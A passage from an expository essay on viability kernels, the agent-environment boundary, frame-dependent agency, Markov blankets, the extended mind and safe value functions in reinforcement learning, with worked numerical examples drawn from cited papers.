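However, $S_\pi$ alone doesn't distinguish unavoidable deaths from those caused by the policy. The forager that turns back at energy 2 dies from 20 of the 25 states. No forager could have survived from 14 of these, but the other six deaths are due to its policy. An engineer who wanted to improve the forager would need this distinction, and drawing it requires considering what else the forager could have done.

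A proponent of the system-centric view can reply that this means comparing several closed systems, each with a different policy. The kernel is then the set of states that belong to $S_\pi$ for at least one policy, and no system has to contain anything that makes choices. This reply seems mathematically right to me, but it still depends on a list of possible policies. If the list included policies that move the forager two places at a time, the kernel would be larger.

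### Death as an event

McShaffrey and Beer study closed systems in continuous time. Their equations include whatever rule the agent follows, so each starting state has one future. They call a state asymptotically viable if an agent starting there never dies, and transiently viable if it eventually does. The set of asymptotically viable states is the continuous-time equivalent of $S_\pi$.

In McShaffrey and Beer's framework, dying is a process that happens inside the viability region, and death is the event that occurs when the state is at the region's edge and moving outwards. At that moment, the agent's variables drop out of the model. They think it is somewhat misleading to equate death with reaching the same temperature as the surroundings, because the organism is gone long before then.

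The usual way to analyse a dynamical system is to find its attractors and the states that lead to each one. Their simplest model, a cell containing two kinds of molecule, shows why this isn't enough. Each kind speeds up the production of the other from food, and both decay. With the parameters they chose, the concentrations $m_1$ and $m_2$ follow

$$\frac{dm_1}{dt} = 1.12\,\frac{m_2^3}{64 + m_2^3} - 0.05\,m_1 \qquad\qquad \frac{dm_2}{dt} = 0.24\,\frac{m_1^3}{64 + m_1^3} - 0.05\,m_2$$

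The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if they add up to more than 20. Its only attractor is within these limits, with concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, which add up to 18.5.

Suppose one cell starts with concentrations of 10 and 9.9, and another with 15 and 4.9. Both totals are 19.9, and without the upper limit both cells would end up at the attractor. In the first cell, $m_1$ rises about twice as fast as $m_2$ falls, so the total soon passes 20 and the cell bursts. In the second, both concentrations fall and the cell survives. An analysis based only on attractors would predict that both survive.

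### New boundaries between life and death

In the borderline case between these two cells, the total rises to the limit of exactly 20, at concentrations of about 14.8 and 5.2, and then falls. Tracing this path backwards in time gives a curve that separates the cells that burst from those that survive. McShaffrey and Beer call this curve a mortality manifold, where a manifold is a curve, a surface or the equivalent in more dimensions.

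They add two other kinds of boundary. An ordering manifold consists of paths that reach two fatal limits at the same time, so it separates states that lead to different causes of death, or to the deaths of different agents. A collapse manifold, which matters when there are several agents, consists of paths on which one agent's death leaves a survivor exactly on the border between two possible outcomes for that survivor. Together with the boundaries that mathematicians already use, these divide the viability region into parts with different outcomes.

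For the single cell, they found one region of survival and three of death, one for each limit. A million simulations from different starting points gave the same four regions. The boundaries explain the regions' shapes, which the simulations alone don't.

McShaffrey and Beer's next model lets the cell move along a line with one kind of food more plentiful towards each end. The cell always moves towards the food it needs for its scarcer molecule. They simulated a million starting states at each of nine positions along the line. The mortality manifolds revealed two thin regions where the cell dies that the simulations had missed. The simulations also produced alternating bands of starting states from which the cell dies for lack of one molecule or the other. The bands look separate at any one position, but those with the same cause of death join up around the ordering manifold, which is a twisted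 surface. This is good evidence that the boundaries can reveal structure that even a very large number of simulations may miss.

The last model has two cells, each with one molecule whose concentration must stay between 0.1 and 10. A higher concentration in the second cell speeds up production in the first, while the first cell slows production in the second. Together they can settle at concentrations of about 7.2 and 4.7. If the first cell dies, the second can survive alone at about 8.8, provided its concentration is above 3.15 at the time. If the second cell dies, the first also dies, because its concentration falls below 0.1 or rises above 10, unless it is exactly at an unstable balance point. The first cell's survival thus depends on the second, and the attractor that keeps them both alive is a property of the two-cell system.

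How the lone cell dies depends partly on a modelling choice. When the second cell disappears, the model sets its effect on the first to the maximum, so the first cell produces its molecule faster than it ever could before and can burst. If the effect fell to zero instead, the first cell would produce nothing and would always starve. It cannot survive alone under either assumption. McShaffrey and Beer designed all three models to demonstrate the method and didn't base them on particular real cells.

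The framework can also handle changes other than death. A dying cell could leave debris that adds variables to the environment, and a dividing cell could add a new agent to the model. This is an advantage over models with a fixed list of variables, such as the ordinary Markov decision process.

### Computing survival

These methods need much more computation as the number of variables grows. Algorithms for finding kernels usually divide the state space into a grid, and Aubin warns that the grid becomes very large beyond four or five dimensions. With 100 points for each variable, four variables need 100 million points, and Beer's circle-catching agent, which has 16 variables, would need $10^{32}$. McShaffrey and Beer don't rely on a grid, but the boundaries they use are also hard to find in many dimensions, and they have yet to work out how these boundaries behave in chaotic systems. The number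 of possible combinations of living agents also doubles with each additional agent, so 30 agents have more than a billion combinations.

Simulations take less memory than grids but can't prove that a system will survive forever, because every simulation has to stop. A more worrying problem with grids is that the computed kernel can be too large. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a widely used algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre that approaches the kernel from outside, so its answer generally includes some states that don't belong there, though the proportion falls as the grid becomes finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that existing methods can therefore label unsafe states as safe, and proposes one that may label safe states as unsafe but not the reverse, whatever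 the grid. Engineers usually prefer that error, because a state wrongly labelled safe can get a machine destroyed.

Even the choice between continuous time and separate steps can change the answer. Aubin's example is a standard model of population growth, in which $x$ is the population as a fraction of its maximum:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x(1 - x) \qquad\qquad x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

In the continuous version on the left, a population that starts between 0 and 1 always stays there. In the version on the right, with $r = 5$, any population between about 0.28 and 0.72 exceeds 1 after one step. For example, 0.5 jumps to 1.25. Other populations exceed 1 later. Infinitely many starting points survive, including 0 and 0.8, but they form a fractal set with a total length of zero, so a starting point picked at random will almost certainly fail. Although the two equations look alike, the one on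 the right isn't an approximation of the other. Aubin shows that a proper approximation with small time steps keeps the population within its limits.

### Survival with an element of chance

The kernel also assumes that no accidents happen. Suppose a predator gives the forager a 1% chance of dying at every step, wherever it is and whatever it does. After 100 steps its chance of still being alive is

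$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and after 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004. No state is safe forever, so the kernel is empty if it requires certain survival. It is equally empty for a forager sitting on the food and for one that is about to starve, which makes it useless for comparing them.

McShaffrey and Beer report the same difficulty in their framework, where random disturbances make every state transiently viable, though one can still compare how long agents are likely to live. In preliminary work with low to moderate noise, they found that the mortality manifolds blur into bands. Expected lifespan changes steeply across a band and much less on either side, so the boundaries they calculate without noise can still be informative.

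Another approach is to require survival with a certain probability, usually over a limited time:

$$\text{Viab}_{p,T}(K) = \{\, x_0 \in K : \text{some policy keeps } x_t \text{ in } K \text{ up to time } T \text{ with probability at least } p \,\}$$

Suppose there is no predator, but each step towards the food fails 10% of the time and leaves the forager where it was. Standing still at the food is always safe, so we can let $T$ be infinite, and the forager's best chance of surviving forever is its chance of reaching the food. From distance 4 with energy 4, it needs four successes in a row, which has probability 0.66. From distance 3 with the same energy, it can fail once and still reach the food, and the probability rises to 0.948. Of the 11 states in the original kernel, eight give at least a 90% chance of surviving forever, six give at least 95%, and only the state at the food gives certainty.

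This version of the kernel still distinguishes safe states from risky ones, but the modeller has to choose the probability and the length of time, since neither follows from the dynamics. Survival also becomes a matter of degree, so an agent can try to maximise it, which makes staying within limits more like maximising a quantity.

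## Is the boundary between agent and environment a fact or a choice?

Computing a viability kernel requires a list of the agent's options, so someone must already have decided which part of the system is the agent. Beer's coupled equations don't settle this, because they keep the same form if we swap the labels "agent" and "environment" and swap the sensory and motor functions to match. In the howling loudspeaker, the amplifier and the room even follow the same equation. The system-centric view therefore needs something besides coupling to explain why the circle-catching disc is an agent and the falling circle is part of its environment.

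### Four conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, raise this problem from within the system-centric tradition. They point out that an agent does things, whereas coupled systems merely affect each other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw four conditions for agency from their account:

- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
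- Source of action: what the system does originates in the system itself.
- Normativity: the system has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its environment.
- Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of those goals.

Barandiaran and colleagues treat the last two as one condition.

The requirement that an agent be the source of its actions should break the symmetry between agent and environment, but "source" is hard to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. This correctly distinguishes a cell that pumps ions through its membrane from one that bursts because water has flowed in. But a bird gliding towards a target also seems to be acting, even though it gets nearly all its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. Another proposal is to look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent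 come before changes in the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues object that the usual measures assume stable statistics and only weak nonlinearity, and that these assumptions don't hold for many coupled systems.

### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues argue that we must choose a reference frame before we can say whether a system has agency. A frame consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They argue separately that agency depends on each of these four choices.

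Their example for individuality comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick can use it to act or to feel their way, and we might count the stick as part of the person depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network together with its random number generator, or only the last few layers.

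To illustrate what it means to be the source of an action, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall's fall originates in the ball and its operator. They argue that any judgement about where an action originates depends on which causes the model includes.

Goals are too easy to find, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees seems to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20. Excluding such cases requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

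Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy may give different actions in different states but always the same action in the same state. Such a policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Because each condition for agency depends on the frame, they infer that agency does too. This inference needs more support, since the conditions might never all hold in the same frame, and the system would then not be an agent in any frame. To show that a particular system's agency depends on the frame, one must find a frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it doesn't. The thermostat is a plausible case. It qualifies if we draw the boundary around the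 device, give it the goal of 20 degrees and count switching the heater as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in the switching rule.

A larger problem is the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. In physics, an object's speed depends on the reference frame, but exact rules convert speeds from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in all frames. An equivalent theory of agency would have to identify what stays the same when the boundary moves, which reinforcement learning does in part.

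### What changes when the boundary moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts with programs that learn to play video games. Such a program often reduces the screen's resolution before processing the image further. This step can be treated as part of the environment or the agent, and the choice affects which policy is optimal.

This example simplifies one of Jiang's and uses invented numbers. A player chooses between two roads. The first leads to door A 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time; otherwise, they lead to door B. The prize is on the left behind door A and on the right behind door B. The player sees through a camera too coarse to distinguish the doors. If the camera belongs to the environment, the doors look identical to the agent, so the optimal policy is to take the first road and go left, which wins 90% of the time. If the camera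 belongs to the agent, the environment presents two different doors. The optimal policy then goes to the correct side of each door and always wins, so it may take either road. A player trained to imitate this policy, but still seeing through the coarse camera, might learn to take the wrong road.

A modeller can move the boundary even further by counting the state of a game's random number generator as part of what the agent observes. Nothing in the game is then left to chance, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every dice roll in advance.

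However, the expected reward of any fixed policy is the same wherever we draw the boundary. The player with the coarse camera wins just as often under either description, but the ideal player we compare it with changes. Similarly, the states from which a forager with a fixed policy never dies are a property of the closed system, so they don't depend on whether we count its energy as part of the forager.

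This is a good argument for the system-centric view, because that view can describe what happens without deciding where the agent ends. But anyone who wants to know how much better the agent could have done needs a boundary, and their purpose often determines where to draw it. An engineer who can reprogram the player but not replace the camera should count the camera as part of the environment. That choice is hardly arbitrary, because it depends on what the engineer can change.

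### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares, which can go left or right. The mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. Suppose experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. If it then goes left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese is.

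Two further experiments show why. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the cheese's location. This confirms that it was responding because of what its choice could achieve. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should also stop responding to changes in how slippery the ice is. Its position therefore matters only as a means to its goal, the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

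A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Likewise, a policy is generally not an agent once it has finished training, although its training process is. By the informal definition, Ashby's homeostat is an agent because it changes its settings when someone connects it the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot isn't an agent, because it doesn't make that change.

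The results depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the goal if we leave out the readings instead. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to a frame, and Abel and colleagues rely on this in their claim about source of action.

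The example supports a weaker conclusion than Abel and colleagues need. All three models correctly describe the same design process, and each includes a decision and a goal. The shorter ones leave something out, but that doesn't make its existence relative to the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a more troubling case. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the model has separate variables for the rules by which things happen, even though the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness by degrees in ordinary causal models, which don't need these variables.

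Kenton and colleagues also show that a frame can be wrong. In one common design for a learning program, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. A detailed model of this system has two agents, and a coarser one has a single agent that tries to increase the reward. Both are accurate. But a model in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is a mere mechanism wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, and experiments on the system would show the error.

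The test is better at finding decisions and goals than at finding individuals. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

### Can agency be objective?

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must draw its own boundary. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent also needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, that observer would be an agent and would need its own observer, and so on. They think living things avoid this regress because an organism distinguishes itself from its environment through its own activity.

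The regress is a problem only if somebody has to choose a frame. A frame could instead be like a set of coordinates, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. But Barandiaran and colleagues are right that some boundaries depend on more than an observer's convenience. A cell keeps building its membrane, and the membrane keeps the cell's chemistry together, while the pen and the lamp do nothing similar for each other.

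Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of a perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. This describes a consequence of the view that Abel and colleagues would largely accept, so it isn't much of an argument against them. The more interesting part of the paper is its proposed objective criterion, which sorts systems into three classes. Class I systems respond to the present input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory, but combine present and past inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

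$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ is the response, $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the current rule, and $\mathcal{G}$ determines how the rule changes. The full version also includes random noise. Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent must be in Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent.

They illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostatic switch, a memristor and a modified memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. The modified one also slowly adjusts its sensitivity to match its recent activity. In plots of output against input, the switch produces two fixed lines, the memristor retraces the same loop, and the modified memristor's loop drifts over time. The drift puts the modified memristor in Class III, although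 it doesn't learn anything.

The criterion is easy to measure in these cases, but it isn't free of frames. Let $x_t$ be the numbers that specify the rule $\mathcal{T}_t$. We can then write the same Class III system as

$$R_t = F(x_t, I_t) \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = H(x_t, I_t)$$

where $F$ and $H$ never change. This is a system with a memory and a fixed rule, which puts it in Class II. Whether a system is in Class II or Class III therefore depends on whether we call some of its variables "memory" or "part of the rule", which is very close to what Abel and colleagues say about adaptivity. One could reply that the rule consists of the variables that change slowly, as they do in the modified memristor. That is a reasonable convention, but it makes the distinction a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how slow is slow enough.

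Thermostats show how uncertain the classification is in practice. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as Class I but "bang bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, as Class II. A thermostat that switches at 19 and 21 degrees has a memory, since between those temperatures the heater's setting depends on what happened earlier. Their simulated switch has no memory, but it changes setting on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything.

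### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the boundary in the statistics. It is part of the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes living things as if they were inferring the causes of their sensations. The framework marks the boundary of a system with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent of each other:

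$$p(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket})\; p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s to simplify calculations with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of his examples. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set off a motion-sensitive alarm. A neighbour, John, has promised to call if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes calls when it is silent. The blanket around John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. If we know the state of both, learning whether there was a burglar doesn't change our estimate of whether John will call.

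Friston and others use blankets more ambitiously, to identify the physical boundaries of organisms and minds. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish these "Friston blankets" from the original "Pearl blankets", and argue that the success of the mathematics in statistical modelling doesn't justify using it to find physical boundaries. A Pearl blanket belongs to a model, and modellers include only the variables they need. If we added the battery of John's phone to the model, it would become part of the blanket, although nothing about John would have changed. Treating a blanket as a boundary in the world requires further philosophical premises.

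Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both kinds are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings. Similarly, 1 is the same number in the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, as in the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. Ramstead also argues that the free energy principle is meant to model boundaries rather than find them in nature, and that these models are useful fictions that researchers can test against data and improve. This is a fair defence of the method, but if blankets are useful fictions, finding one doesn't show that the boundary between agent and environment is a fact.

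Even if blankets are real, their number makes it hard to use them to locate an agent's boundary. Suppose the weather affects a room's temperature, the temperature affects a sensor, and the sensor affects a switch. If we ignore the heater, the sensor reading is a blanket around the switch, and the room's temperature is a blanket around the sensor and switch together. The statistics give no reason to prefer either blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a defence of the free energy principle, reports a proof that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets, if the blankets may leak a little. This answers critics who say that some interesting systems have none, but it also means that having a blanket does little to distinguish agents from anything else.

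Like Beer's equations, blankets are symmetric. The formula stays the same if we swap "inside" and "outside", and what is sensory for one side is active for the other, so we can't use a blanket to tell which side is the agent either.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that published definitions of the blanket are not equivalent, and gave a counterexample to one of the theory's original central results. They add that this doesn't rule out the general ideas. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the objections to an earlier focus on fixed blankets. Its method allows blankets to move and change as a system exchanges matter with its surroundings, which makes it more suitable for organisms, but it still detects objects in general rather than agents.

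### Does the mind extend into the environment?

Some philosophers go further and conclude from coupling that parts of the environment can belong to a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the information in his notebook is always available, he trusts it without question, and it guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

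Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that it is a mistake to conclude that something is part of a person's mind just because the person is coupled to it. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. In one of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the room's temperature, which in turn depends on the strip. The strip and the room are closely coupled, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. Similarly, Otto's thinking might take place only in his brain, even if it depends on the notebook at every step.

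This is a strong objection to any argument that relies on coupling alone. Clark replies that his argument doesn't, because although coupling makes the notebook reliably available to Otto, the notebook counts as part of Otto's memory because of the role it plays. The disagreement is then about how closely that role has to match the role of ordinary human memory. Adams and Aizawa point out that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle. If memory requires such features, the notebook is excluded, but an alien that remembers everything equally well may be excluded too. If memory only has to store information and guide action, the notebook qualifies, and it becomes harder to exclude a phone or a library. The argument therefore needs an account of what makes a process mental, and facts about what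 is coupled to Otto don't provide one.

Markov blankets don't help here either. *There is no "inference within a model"*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether minds extend beyond the body. One can draw a blanket around Otto's brain or around Otto and his notebook, just as one can around the switch or around the switch and sensor.

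Whether Otto and his notebook together form an agent is a separate question. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that only a definition of agency based on autonomy, like that of Barandiaran and colleagues, can show that systems made of humans and machines are autonomous agents, and that a definition based on intentions can't.

The system-centric view does not depend on the extended mind thesis. Beer treats brain, body and environment as one system because their joint dynamics explain behaviour, which they could do even if thinking took place only in the brain. If someone changed the address in Otto's notebook, he would go to the wrong place. We would have to mention the notebook to explain why, whether or not it was part of his mind.

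## Can each description be translated into the other?

If someone changes the address in Otto's notebook, we can describe his walk by saying either that he now has a false belief about where the museum is, or that the altered page leads him down a different street. An agent-centric description is easy to turn into a system-centric one once we know the environment's rule, because that rule and the agent's policy together make a closed system. The reverse is harder because trajectories don't include rewards or beliefs, but several theorems show how to supply them.

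### Replacing a limit with a penalty

Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning often subtract a large penalty from the reward when the robot crashes or falls over. Enough reward could outweigh this penalty, whereas no amount of reward can make up for crossing a limit on an essential variable. For the can-collecting robot, the penalty of 3 for a flat battery was too small. It would have to be above 6 for recharging whenever the battery is low to earn more reward than always searching.

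Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out when a penalty has the same effect as a limit. A policy $\pi$ earns discounted rewards until it fails at some time $T$, and then pays a penalty $p$. The value of a state is the most that any policy can earn from it:

$$V_p(x) = \max_\pi \Big[\, \sum_{t<T} \gamma^t r_t \;-\; \gamma^{T} p \,\Big]$$

If the policy never fails, the sum goes on forever and includes no penalty. Massiani and colleagues proved that there is always a finite threshold for the penalty $p$ above which every optimal policy that starts in the viability kernel stays there. Such a policy also earns as much as any safe policy can, and raising the penalty further changes nothing inside the kernel.

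The proof uses the fact that every policy eventually fails outside the kernel, so raising the penalty lowers the value there without limit. Inside the kernel, at least one policy never incurs the penalty, so the value is never lower than that policy's return. If the penalty is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore always suboptimal.

This argument requires deterministic dynamics and bounded rewards. It also requires that an agent outside the kernel always fails within some fixed time, because otherwise it might delay failure until discounting made the penalty negligible. The forager meets this condition because it never lasts more than four steps outside the kernel. Smooth equations of motion often violate it in theory. Massiani and colleagues cite landing honeybees, which slow down as they approach a surface, keeping the projected time to touchdown constant. A bee that followed the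 equation exactly would never land, but real bees extend their legs and touch the surface.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose staying safe earns nothing, while leaving the kernel earns 1 per step for ten steps and then incurs the penalty. Leaving is worse than staying if

$$p > \frac{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^9}{\gamma^{10}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ten rewards are worth 6.51 at the start and the penalty is discounted to 35% of its size, so the threshold is about 18.7. With a penalty of 10, leaving would be worth 3.03, so the agent would leave. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the rewards are worth about 2, but the penalty is discounted to less than a thousandth of its size, so the threshold is 2,046. The general formula in *Safe Value Functions* gives slightly higher thresholds, 19.7 and 2,047, because it allows for one more reward at the moment of failure. The formula guarantees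 safety but doesn't always give the lowest penalty that works.

A short-sighted agent therefore needs an enormous penalty if failure comes long after the mistake that caused it. One remedy is to penalise an earlier state from which failure is already certain, if the engineer can identify one.

Looking further ahead does not always help, though. In another of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it has driven to the far end, and gains 1 per second while it falls off the near edge. Suppose it starts at the near edge, the drive takes five seconds and the fall takes one. If discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every half second, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 6.9 for driving to be the better choice. The threshold drops to 4.4 if rewards shrink by that factor every second, but rises again to 5.4 if they do so every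 ten seconds, because more of the drive's losses then count.

The penalty needed also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must not crash or drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target height, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near that height at any speed, a satellite already moving too fast to be saved could also earn the reward, and the penalty had to be 111.

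### Reading the kernel off the values

The translation also works in reverse, because a large enough penalty makes the values inside the kernel higher than those outside it. In the simplest case, the agent receives no rewards, only a penalty of 1 for dying. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the forager's 11 safe states all have a value of 0, because it can avoid the penalty forever. A forager that will die on the next step has a value of −0.9, and one with four steps left has a value of −0.66. Someone given only these values can identify the kernel as the states with value 0, and can calculate how long a forager in any other state has left.

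Other rewards can move the dividing line away from zero. When Massiani and colleagues penalised the satellite for moving fast, many safe states had negative values, and the line had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. Using zero would have identified only part of the kernel, and a satellite might not have been able to stay inside that part.

These results concern exact values. Learning programs usually approximate them with a neural network, in which changing the value of one state can change the values of others, so a very large penalty outside the kernel might distort the values inside it. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when the values are approximated is an open question.

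### Allowing some risk

The equivalence no longer holds if the designers will accept a small chance of failure. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.1$ can stay safe and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. If the penalty for failing is $p$, taking the reward is worth $1 - 0.1p$. If the designers would tolerate one failure in ten, the agent should take the reward with a probability of 0.1. But it will always take the reward if the penalty is below 10 and never if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability is equally good. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that a penalty alone may not produce the policy the designers want.

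Chance in the environment causes a related problem. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over if some policy is safe under every possible disturbance. If no state offers that guarantee, they expect penalties to make the resulting policies worse at the original task. Reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted several versions of the kernel to deal with uncertainty. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that the agent can stay safe against an adversary, while *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires safety with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of safety over a limited time. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stays closer to the original way of computing a kernel. It learns the kernel round by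 round instead of fitting a single value for the infinite future.

In a deterministic world, a penalty of 20 for death and a penalty of 20 million can produce exactly the same behaviour. Nobody could then tell from the agent's behaviour how bad death is for it compared with other outcomes, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern's method needs gambles. A penalty can therefore replace a limit without making the limit a matter of degree, but only if the agent never has to choose between risks.

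### Sums and worst moments

Engineers who work on reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can be driven into, often use a different kind of value:

$$V_{\text{worst}}(x) = \max_\pi \, \min_{t \ge 0} \, \ell(x_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance from failure, so the value is the smallest distance along the path, which later success cannot raise. The best policy makes this smallest distance as large as possible.

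If we measure the forager's distance from failure by its energy, a forager at distance 3 from the food with full energy has a value of 2. It has 2 units left just before it reaches the food, and no other route would leave it with more. A forager at distance 4 has a value of 1, and one at distance 5 has a value of 0, because it will die. The kernel consists of the states with values above zero, and we can find it without a penalty or discount.

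Ranking paths by their sum can give a different order from ranking them by their worst moment. Suppose one route leaves a forager with energy levels of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another with 4, 4, 4 and 1. The second has the higher total, 13 against 12, but its lowest level is 1 rather than 3. Choosing by either criterion means maximising something, either the total or the lowest level, so a maximiser need not trade survival for reward.

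The kernel alone does not rank anything within its boundary. Suppose one forager earns a reward for every step that ends at the food, and another earns a reward for every step that ends alive somewhere else. The first will stay on the food. The second will spend three of every four steps away from it and return just in time to eat. With a large enough penalty for dying, both reward functions yield the same kernel of 11 states, so we could not recover either reward from it. Translating a maximiser into a kernel therefore loses the maximiser's preferences among ways of staying alive.

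### What the original good regulator theorem proved

Beliefs are harder to translate than limits. To prove that successful regulators need models, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator whose action $R$, together with the state $S$ of the regulated system, determines an outcome $Z$. It counts regulation as successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they are as predictable as possible.

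The proof's main lemma is that, in any given state of the system, all the actions the most successful regulator takes lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by more often choosing the action that led to the more common one. We can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the rest, which leaves a regulator whose action is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this function a model. They acknowledged that other regulators could be equally successful without being models, but considered those unnecessarily complex.

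This definition of success is odd. A broken heater that always leaves the house at exactly freezing point meets it, because the outcome is perfectly predictable. The definition of a model is also very weak, as Richens and colleagues objected. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives an example in which the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees, which contains no information about where the hole is.

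John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof also assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. A regulator that copies what it sees would then count as a model. Wentworth's repair applies when information arrives in two stages and the regulator should store as little of it as possible. Suppose you read a weather forecast in the morning, and in the afternoon you learn the odds for a bet on rain. If any odds might come up, you need to remember the probability of rain but nothing else in the forecast. More generally, Wentworth proved that a regulator that stores as little as possible, while still choosing optimally in a sufficiently varied set of later tasks, must store information equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's states. This is a real model, but the theorem needs much stronger conditions to guarantee that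 the regulator has one.

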